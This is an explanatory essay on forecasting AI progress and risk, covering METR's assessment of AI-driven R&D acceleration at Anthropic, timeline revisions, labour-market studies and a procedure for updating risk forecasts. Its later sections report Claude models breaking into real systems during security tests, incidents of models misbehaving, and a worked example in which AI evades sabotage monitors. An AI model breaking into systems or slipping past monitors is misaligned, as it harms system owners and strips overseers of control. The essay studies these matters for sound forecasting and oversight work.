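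The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team also guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

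Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

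The result also depends on where the faster period starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's earlier figures, shows the speed-up rising from 1.86 times to 4.28 times if that period starts at Claude Opus 4.6 instead of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. A short series that ends with one very strong model can produce almost any growth rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

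Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it lists what it had to leave out. It also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't assume that seeing the evidence would settle the matter.

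### How far a 4% surprise should move a forecast

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, adding 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, to a baseline of 1. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

With the 1.4 figure, the same calculation gives an acceleration of only 1.3, which would have been much less surprising. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the group uses, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. So how badly the model failed depends partly on whether other companies' models belong in the comparison.

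Bayes' rule shows how much the report should change a forecaster's mind. Suppose the chance of a real 1.7-fold acceleration was 4% beforehand, and that METR had a 60% chance of finding what it found if the acceleration was real. Let f be the chance that METR would have found the same thing if it was not:

chance it is real = (0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × f)

The chance rises to 20% if f is 10%, and to about 56% if f is 2%. An insider who has seen METR's hidden evidence may reasonably use 2%, but an outsider who knows that other analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9 has better reason to use 10%.

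But 4% is too low a starting point for anyone who doubts the model. Suppose the forecaster had given the model a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and had put the chance of the acceleration at 30% if it was. The starting chance is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 9%. After the report, it rises to 38% if f is 10% and to 75% if f is 2%. The chance that the model is badly wrong also rises, from 20% to between 34% and 53%. Allowing a modest chance that the model is badly wrong therefore makes a large revision much easier to justify, provided that the forecaster allows for errors in both directions.

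### The forecasts of November 2026

The November update reports that all its authors expect the researcher milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will reach the expert milestone before 2028. Its forecasts are based on several methods.

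| Method | Date for the researcher milestone |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent progress in research judgement along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, in which software alone drives very fast growth | 2027 |
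| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives an earlier date if Anthropic keeps improving its models at the recent pace, whether or not AI is causing the faster progress. The November revision is therefore more robust than the 1.7 figure on its own.

The last method is the weakest. It runs the August model many times with different settings and discards every run that does not match METR's estimate of 1.7. This treats the estimate as exact, which amounts to setting K to 1 in the updating rule used for one miss, although METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. The method also keeps fewer than one run in 25, even with Kokotajlo's settings. If the model is missing something important, the remaining runs may match the estimate for the wrong reasons, like the old climate models whose errors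 cancelled. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May gave slower results, because it meant that AI had been speeding up research less abruptly.

A forecaster could instead combine the new runs with the old forecast. Suppose the filtered model gives a 90% chance of the researcher milestone by the end of 2027, and the August forecast gave 25%. If the filtered model gets a weight of between 38% and 75%, the range from the Bayes calculation, and the August forecast gets the rest, the combined chance is between 50% and 74%. "Likely in 2027" is therefore a fair reading of the evidence for someone who largely trusts METR, but a little strong for someone who does not.

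### Why the August model failed

The authors considered changing both the model's settings and its structure, but they called this work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the new modelling might contain errors.

Their calculations suggest two likely faults in the August settings, which may have underestimated how useful AI had already become. AI's contribution to research seems to have grown more per point on the capability index than the model assumed. In the runs that match METR's estimate, AI also tends to have better research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments are worth doing. In the middle case, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

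Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much more useful AI would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If algorithms normally account for 60% of progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace (0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 ≈ 2). Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

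Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so staff must work about seven times as fast to make algorithms improve 2.7 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a speed-up of very roughly 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported informally in October.

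In August Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2. To reach Cotra's figure of 10 in under three months, uplift minus one would have to double 3.2 times, or about once a month, whereas he had assumed it would double every five months. Growth that fast is hard to believe, so either his August figure was far too low or Cotra's is far too high. The reports from Anthropic's staff are more consistent with each other. A rise from 4 in April to 12 in October implies a doubling about every three months, close to the 3.5 months that the authors had calculated and Kokotajlo had set aside. If the staff were right all along, the August forecast failed because its authors discounted good evidence too heavily.

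Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint. He was surprised mainly that the report surprised so many people, since researchers inside the companies had been warning of fast progress for some time. If the November revision was that easy to foresee, the August forecast had not been corrected enough.

### The sceptics' reply

Staff reports may be too high. The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli published a largely supportive explanation of METR's report, then changed his mind within weeks. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) points out that the figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff replied with emoji. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule under which quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles their combined speed, so making everyone 7 times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times the staff. If Anthropic's best AI gave that speedup, the company would rather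 lose 98% of its researchers than lose the AI, and Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older model. Under the same rule, that implies a speed-up of 1 ÷ √0.6, or about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Asking about headcount is better than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them compare AI with something whose value they know. But the researchers were comparing the best AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, and they may get less from AI than Anthropic's researchers do. The true figure for Anthropic is probably well above 1.3 and below 12.

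Tadepalli's most useful objection is that METR did not rule out a large role for the computing power researchers use for experiments, although it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew to twice its usual trend, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That would be roughly a quarter of the extra pace METR found. However, the effects of AI and of computing power are hard to separate. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experiments, so some of the growth in computing power could itself be an effect of AI.

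He also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models during 2026. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, he argues, a lab that started behind should have fallen further behind. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but DeepMind may have stronger unreleased models than outsiders assumed, and it has more computing power than most rivals.

The sceptics have the stronger case on the expert milestone, which is AI that can match top experts at nearly everything. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company that builds AI, which is relevant to whether AI can automate AI research. That measurement is much weaker evidence about medicine, law or management, where AI may need data that nobody has collected and results can take years to appear. The forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of reaching the milestone before 2028 depends on a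 link between AI research and these other fields that METR did not test.

Tadepalli also accuses people of updating strongly on alarming evidence and only weakly on reassuring evidence. The AI Futures Project doesn't fit that description well. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median about four years later between January 2025 and January 2026, when progress looked slower, and has since moved his dates earlier by a similar amount. Such revisions can be rational, but if the researcher milestone arrives in 2027, his January 2025 forecast will have been closer than most of the revisions that followed it.

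## Repeating the measurement, in studies of AI's effect on work

Forecasters of AI timelines had to estimate how much faster AI makes programmers, and they relied heavily on what programmers told them. Researchers can also measure AI's effects on work directly, and repeat the measurement when a result is surprising or disputed. But AI tools can change a lot between measurements, so a different second result doesn't necessarily mean the first was wrong.

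### From 47% of jobs to 9%

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They built the figure in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and labelled each as automatable or not.
2. They described every occupation by nine scores from a US government database, for requirements such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, which they expected machines to find hard.
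3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They added up the workers in all occupations with a probability above 70%.

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and got 9% for the United States. They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability, but about three-quarters of the clerks in the survey worked in groups or dealt with people face to face. The three researchers estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with workers' tasks and other characteristics, then calculated a new probability for each worker.

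The 70% cutoff made the two results look further apart than they were. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an average probability of 75%. Scoring the whole occupation puts all 100 at high risk. If half the workers have a probability of 85% and half have 65%, scoring them individually puts only 50 at high risk, although the average is the same. Such statistical estimates also tend to cluster towards the middle, which moves more workers below the cutoff. A second OECD study, in 2018, estimated that 14% of workers across 32 countries were at high risk.

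Frey and Osborne replied in 2018 that people had misread their figure as a forecast of mass unemployment, when it showed only which jobs machines might become able to do. The original paper supports them, since it did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear. But it gave only a loose timescale, perhaps a decade or two, so no later employment figure could show that the estimate was wrong.

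In a 2024 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne wrote that generative AI had weakened some of the barriers to automation they had relied on, especially in creative work and in social tasks that can be done remotely. They still expected in-person work to be harder to automate. The OECD's better data on tasks could not have corrected for this, because its estimates started from the same 2013 judgements about what machines could do.

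### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, so the developers could not save the easier ones for AI. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

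| Source of the figure | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| METR's measurement | +19% |

The measured slowdown had a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Even after finishing the work, the developers believed AI had sped them up, misjudging its effect by 39 percentage points.

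Suppose a forecaster had expected a 38% saving, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The trial's interval implies a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. Under the updating rule for one miss, K is then 0.82, and the new estimate is that tasks take about 9% longer with AI. The forecaster should have stopped expecting a large saving for experienced developers using the tools of early 2025 on code they knew well.

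Most forecasters wanted to know how AI would affect other programmers, using later tools. Suppose this forecaster thinks the difference between the trial's effect and the effect for programmers in general a year later has a standard deviation of 30 points. The trial is then a much less precise observation of the effect being forecast, K falls to 0.29, and the estimate moves only from a 38% saving to a 22% saving. The 30-point figure is a guess, but anyone who used the trial to forecast AI's future effects had to make a similar guess.

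METR was also cautious about the result, writing in a note on how it communicates its research that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers" (METR, 2025). The first conclusion is a reason to discount staff reports of large speed-ups, including those behind some AI timelines. The trial gave forecasters such as Lifland reason to revise their dates somewhat, but it provided little evidence about tools that did not exist yet.

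### A follow-up with missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect. Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were already citing the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

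METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

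Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, an average saving of 23%. If the developer holds back three of those four tasks from the study, the average saving on the remaining seven is 11%. Random assignment does not correct this, because the developer holds the tasks back before METR assigns any.

METR therefore thinks the true time savings were probably larger than it measured, but it adds that these choices affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tested how large the correction might be. It starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and reaches about 20% with assumptions that its author deliberately chose to favour AI. Even 20% is far below what the experts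 had forecast for the weaker tools of early 2025.

Besides the problem of missing tasks, METR could not be sure how many hours a task had taken, because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. Some also produced work of different quality with and without AI.

METR decided to change the study design, and each option it listed has a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to accept working without AI, but they cover less of a developer's normal work. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks stops developers from holding any back, but the tasks are less realistic than ones they chose themselves. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the problem of missing tasks but put off even more of AI's keenest users and make small effects harder to detect.

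In May, METR (2026) published a survey that it calls a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. METR asked respondents separately how much AI increases the speed of their work and how much it increases the value. A programmer might use AI to write a tool in one hour instead of ten, but the speed-up adds little value if the tool is barely worth having. The separate questions address a weakness of the trials, but they rely on the kind of self-report that the first trial had shown to be unreliable.

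### Young workers in exposed jobs

Three Stanford economists have repeatedly measured a different effect, that of AI on young people's employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. The economists sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate, and track employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

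By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

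| Edition | Data up to | Main result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Adjusted for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Adjusted for changes at each firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison, without adjustment |

The last of the three results uses a different method, so the three together don't establish a steady rise. With the simple comparison throughout, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

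The older method compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles are not mistaken for an effect of AI. For the most exposed fifth of occupations, its estimate shrank from −11.7 log points (for small changes, one log point is about one percent) in the first edition to −5.3 now, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For the next most exposed fifth, the estimate barely changed and remains clearly negative.

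Between editions, the economists also improved how they matched job titles to measures of exposure, and filled in missing occupations from workers' job histories. The new edition therefore revised the estimates for earlier months as well as adding new ones. The economists say the firm-adjusted estimates are the most sensitive to the corrections, but they do not separate the effect of the corrections from that of the newer data.

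The economists published both sets of figures when they dropped a method whose results were weakening, a change that would normally be suspicious. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much AI caused. They defend the simple comparison because it needs no modelling choices. That makes it easier to reproduce but leaves out a useful check on other causes.

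Brynjolfsson and colleagues have become more careful about attributing their findings to AI. Their August 2025 edition presented the findings as evidence consistent with AI "beginning to have a significant and disproportionate impact" on entry-level workers. After the November 2025 edition, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the diagnosis was flawed and suggested rising interest rates as another explanation. The new edition calls its findings descriptive and tests several alternative explanations.

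Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changes the difference between the fifths most and least exposed to AI, which stays at about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts it to 9 points. This could be because the pandemic harmed recent graduates' education. It could also be because AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

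The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, and the survey's confidence interval included zero. The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. The gap in white-collar industries is therefore much better supported than a 19% gap among young Americans in general.

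### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in hiring. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

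Falls in hiring and departures can nearly cancel out. Suppose a company has 100 young employees in exposed jobs, and each year it hires 25 and loses 25. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, it hires 18 and loses about 19, so its young workforce shrinks by only about one person a year. The Banque de France reports that total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms. A young person looking for a first job would still notice, because there would be seven fewer openings a year.

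Canadian researchers found less sign of an effect. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The researchers could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the pandemic recovery, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that hiring also slowed regardless of exposure, which points to a general cause. A later Statistics Canada study, described in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, also found little evidence that AI caused the decline. The Bank of Canada, however, reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations increasingly struggle to find work.

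Some of the disagreement may come from the studies covering different age groups. The Canadian figures that Signal49 cites cover ages 15 to 29, while the Stanford gap is for ages 22 to 25. If the 22-to-25 group made up 30% of young workers in exposed jobs and AI affected nobody else, a 19% gap would shrink to about 6% in the wider group. A gap of that size is easy to miss among other changes in the economy. AI may also have affected the two countries differently.

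### How quickly a result goes out of date

The Stanford gap widened by four points in eleven months, so a six-month-old edition is probably off by only about two points. The choice of method matters far more, because controlling for education halves the difference between the most and least exposed jobs. The economists now update their main results every month, which keeps the figures current but can't show what caused the gap.

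The trial date matters much more for METR's results. The raw results for returning developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster, a change of 37 points, between trials that began six months apart. Random variation and missing tasks make the true change uncertain, but tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole programming tasks, had spread widely in the meantime.

The first trial measured AI's effect on programmers with an uncertainty of 9.4 points. If that effect can change over a year with a standard deviation of 20 points, the total uncertainty about the current effect a year later is √(9.4² + 20²), or about 22 points. Using four times as many tasks in the first trial would have halved its own uncertainty but reduced the total only to about 21 points. Repeating the original trial after a year would reduce the total to about 9 points, provided that developers were still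 willing to work without AI.

A careful trial can therefore be out of date by the time the analysis is finished. The interval of 2% to 39% describes the uncertainty about AI's effect on 16 developers in early 2025. A forecaster who quotes it in late 2026 without giving the trial's date will make the evidence about current tools look far more precise than it is.

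## Rules for revising forecasts of AI risk

Forecasts of AI risk estimate the chance that AI will cause very great harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. Forecasters usually correct a forecast by waiting for the outcome and measuring the error. That hardly works for catastrophes, which nobody can repeat the way METR could repeat its programming trial when the tools changed. This is one reason why experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction could differ eightfold in the 2022 tournament.

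### Why these forecasts are hard to correct

Suppose one forecaster thinks AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, and another thinks the chance is 3%. A year without a catastrophe favours the first forecaster by 0.995 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. It would take about 27 such years to reach 2 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by 6 to 1, but a severe enough one would leave nobody to revise the forecasts.

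A warning can also prevent the event it describes. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which AI models misbehaved. If no catastrophe follows, the people who warned of one may have been wrong, or companies may have listened to them. To distinguish these cases, a forecaster can publish one estimate of the risk if companies change nothing and another that accounts for their likely response.

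AI companies hold much of the evidence about risk. Cotra considers their public claims about safety too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. The companies can also misjudge their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three. In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anyone who used the July count as an indicator of risk would have relied on a figure that was a quarter too low.

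The forecasters often have a stake in the result as well. Anthropic's chief executive and another senior official make the final decision on its risk assessments, and the company earns its money from the models being assessed. A low risk rating makes a model easier to release, while a forecast of very powerful AI may attract investors. Outside evaluators depend on companies for continued access, and safety organisations may find it easier to raise money when the risk looks high. A stake doesn't prove that an estimate is biased. Economists can measure bias in an energy agency's forecasts by comparing them with outcomes, but there are too few outcomes to do this for forecasts of AI risk.

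### A revision procedure

Forecasters can still revise in an orderly way by following nine steps, each based on something that went wrong or right in another forecast.

1. Archive every vintage, with its data and code. Hoekstra could chart the IEA's solar errors only because the old outlooks were still available.
2. Name the indicators and the dates for checking them in advance. The OBR kept forecasting a recovery in British productivity that was always a few years away, and a fixed date would have made that harder.
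3. State which results would change the forecast, and by how much. When METR's findings on Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project, its authors had to decide after seeing them how much weight they deserved.
4. Split each error into inputs, model and judgement. Without that split, Hansen might have cut his 1988 climate model's response to greenhouse gases by at least twice as much as the evidence supported.
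5. Compare the forecast with a simple benchmark. In the 2022 tournament, neither group of forecasters beat a rule that continued the current trend.
6. Report number updates and method changes separately. The EIA's 2026 outlook combined a new tax law with a changed electricity model, so readers can't tell how much each lowered its solar projections.
7. Keep the question fixed, or publish answers to both the old version and the new one. The AI Futures Project's dates from before and after August 2026 rest on different assumptions about whether anyone will slow AI down.
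8. Test the run of revisions for drift and excess movement. The Fed raised its forecast of 2022 inflation four times in a row, while forecasters in the American intelligence tournament changed their minds too much.
9. Have outsiders review the forecast and the process. The Bank of England published its detailed test of its own errors after the Bernanke review recommended investigating them.

Testing for drift needs care when the event is rare, because a correct forecast for a fixed deadline can fall a little every year that the event doesn't happen. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one within ten years is 9.6%, and after a year without one, the chance for the remaining nine is 8.6%. A forecaster could mistake this fall for under-correction. To avoid this, a forecaster can track revisions to the risk in one future year, such as 2035, assuming that no catastrophe comes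 first. Forecasts of the indicators are also worth testing, because their outturns arrive much more often.

### The procedure applied to an invented forecast

Every January, an imaginary safety office forecasts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that year, meaning an event that kills more than 1,000 people. In January 2027, its staff think there is an 80% chance that AI companies' safeguards work well, which would make the risk 0.5%, and a 20% chance that they are weak, which would make it 3%. The forecast is therefore 1.0% (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3%).

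The office names two indicators to check in December. One is the number of times an AI agent breaks into an outside computer system during the year. The other is the share of planted acts of sabotage that companies' monitoring systems miss in a test conducted by outsiders. The office forecasts six break-ins and a miss rate of 10%, and it publishes in advance what each result would mean.

| Result in December | Chance if safeguards work | Chance if safeguards are weak | Effect on the odds of weak safeguards |
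|---|---|---|---|
| 10 break-ins or fewer | 70% | 40% | × 0.57 |
| More than 10 break-ins | 30% | 60% | × 2 |
| Monitors miss 20% or less | 90% | 40% | × 0.44 |
| Monitors miss more than 20% | 10% | 60% | × 6 |

In December the office counts seven break-ins, close to its forecast, but the monitors miss 30% of the sabotage. The odds of weak safeguards started at 0.25, a 20% chance. The break-in count multiplies the odds by 0.57 and the missed sabotage multiplies them by 6, giving 0.86, a 46% chance. This assumes that the two results are independent for any given state of the safeguards. The risk of catastrophe rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. The office ignores the absence of a catastrophe in 2027 because it would lower the odds of weak safeguards by less than 3%.

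If the staff had chosen the percentages after seeing the result, they could easily have explained it away. They might have decided that even good safeguards had a 25% chance of producing a miss rate above 20%, perhaps because the test was unusually hard. The multiplier would then have been 2.4 instead of 6, and the risk would have risen only to 1.1%.

Next, the office works out why its forecast of the miss rate was 20 percentage points too low. Its model had given 14%, but staff lowered the figure to 10% because companies had promised better monitors, so judgement accounts for 4 points. Companies also released stronger AI models than the office had assumed. Rerunning the calculation with the AI models actually released gives 20%, so inputs account for another 6 points. The last 10 points come from a fault in the office's model or from chance. The office also compares its forecast with a benchmark,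 the previous year's miss rate of 12%, which would have been slightly more accurate.

The staff conclude that their model underestimates how well AI can avoid monitors. They raise their estimate of the risk under weak safeguards from 3% to 4%. This is a method change, and they report its effect separately. The companies promise to repair their monitors. The office estimates a 60% chance that they will do so in time, and a 1.0% risk if they do.

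| Stage | Risk for the year |
|---|---|
| January 2027 forecast | 1.0% |
| After the number update | 1.7% |
| After the method change, with no repairs | 2.1% |
| January 2028 forecast, allowing for repairs (0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2.1) | 1.4% |

Someone who saw only the first and last figures would think the test had barely mattered. With the 2.1% figure, the office shows the companies what could happen if they break their promise, and avoids looking alarmist if they keep it. An outside reviewer should pay most attention to the change from 3% to 4%, because no published rule determined its size.

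### Interim updates to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment. Countries at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for it. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the independent authors had full control of the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

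The first edition came out in January 2025, and its authors soon found that a yearly report was too slow. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models were new when the first edition appeared, and by the autumn millions of people were using them every day.

The International AI Safety Report therefore added shorter Key Updates. Its *First key update* (2025), on abilities and risks, came out on 15 October. The second, on managing risks and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Readers had waited about nine months for the first update, but both updates and a new edition came out in less than four months.

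The International AI Safety Report is updated much faster than the IPCC's reports, but it summarises evidence and doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. Policymakers can therefore learn from an update that the evidence has changed, but not how much to revise their estimates of the risk.

### Greenblatt's test of an early-2027 forecast

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, late 2025), Ryan Greenblatt explains how to tell whether that forecast is failing.

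Greenblatt first made the claim testable by specifying that powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research, most remote scientific research and most remote office work. The forecast has failed if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He then worked backwards from a hypothetical arrival in March 2027 to what should happen before it.

| Date | Speed-up for research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes |
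|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | AI replaces them | Virtually all research engineering |

Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true and expected December 2026 to look like the March row. He also wrote that if the June milestones were met, he would raise the 6% to perhaps 15% and bring forward his median date for fully automated AI research to about mid-2029.

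Few AI forecasters have done this as thoroughly, but he did not specify how to measure the speed-up. Anthropic's staff reported a 4x speed-up in April 2026, ahead of his June milestone, while answers from OpenAI's researchers implied a figure closer to 1.3x. He had warned that this indicator would be hard to settle, and had also required AI to complete multi-week tasks. His revenue forecast was easier to check. He expected AI companies to earn around $100 billion a year by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached that figure in July 2026.

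The final result may be weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic gave no probability, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, the result will favour his 6% over a 50% forecast by only 1.9 to 1 (0.94 ÷ 0.5), whereas if it has arrived, the result will favour the 50% forecast by about 8 to 1.

### When a threshold triggers action

Some AI companies tie their safety measures to capability thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge, partly because an executive saw no sense in making it alone while competitors pressed ahead.

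The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a threshold for AI that automates research. If a model crosses it and Anthropic's public risk report leaves out important information, Anthropic must get an outside review. Crossing the threshold would delay development only in some circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

Anthropic would meet the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Dramatic acceleration requires three things:

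- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally improve AI 9-fold in a year, they would have to improve it 81-fold (9 × 9) in the same time.

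In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, Cotra argued that the company had already met it, citing METR's estimate that progress there had become 1.9 times as fast. If METR's stated uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that progress became at least twice as fast is about 37%.

Cotra's case is better than that number suggests, because the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, and it doesn't require AI to have caused all of it. But the public figures can't show whether the trend will lead to even faster acceleration. Cotra's reading is reasonable, though someone relying only on those figures could fairly say "nearly".

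METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

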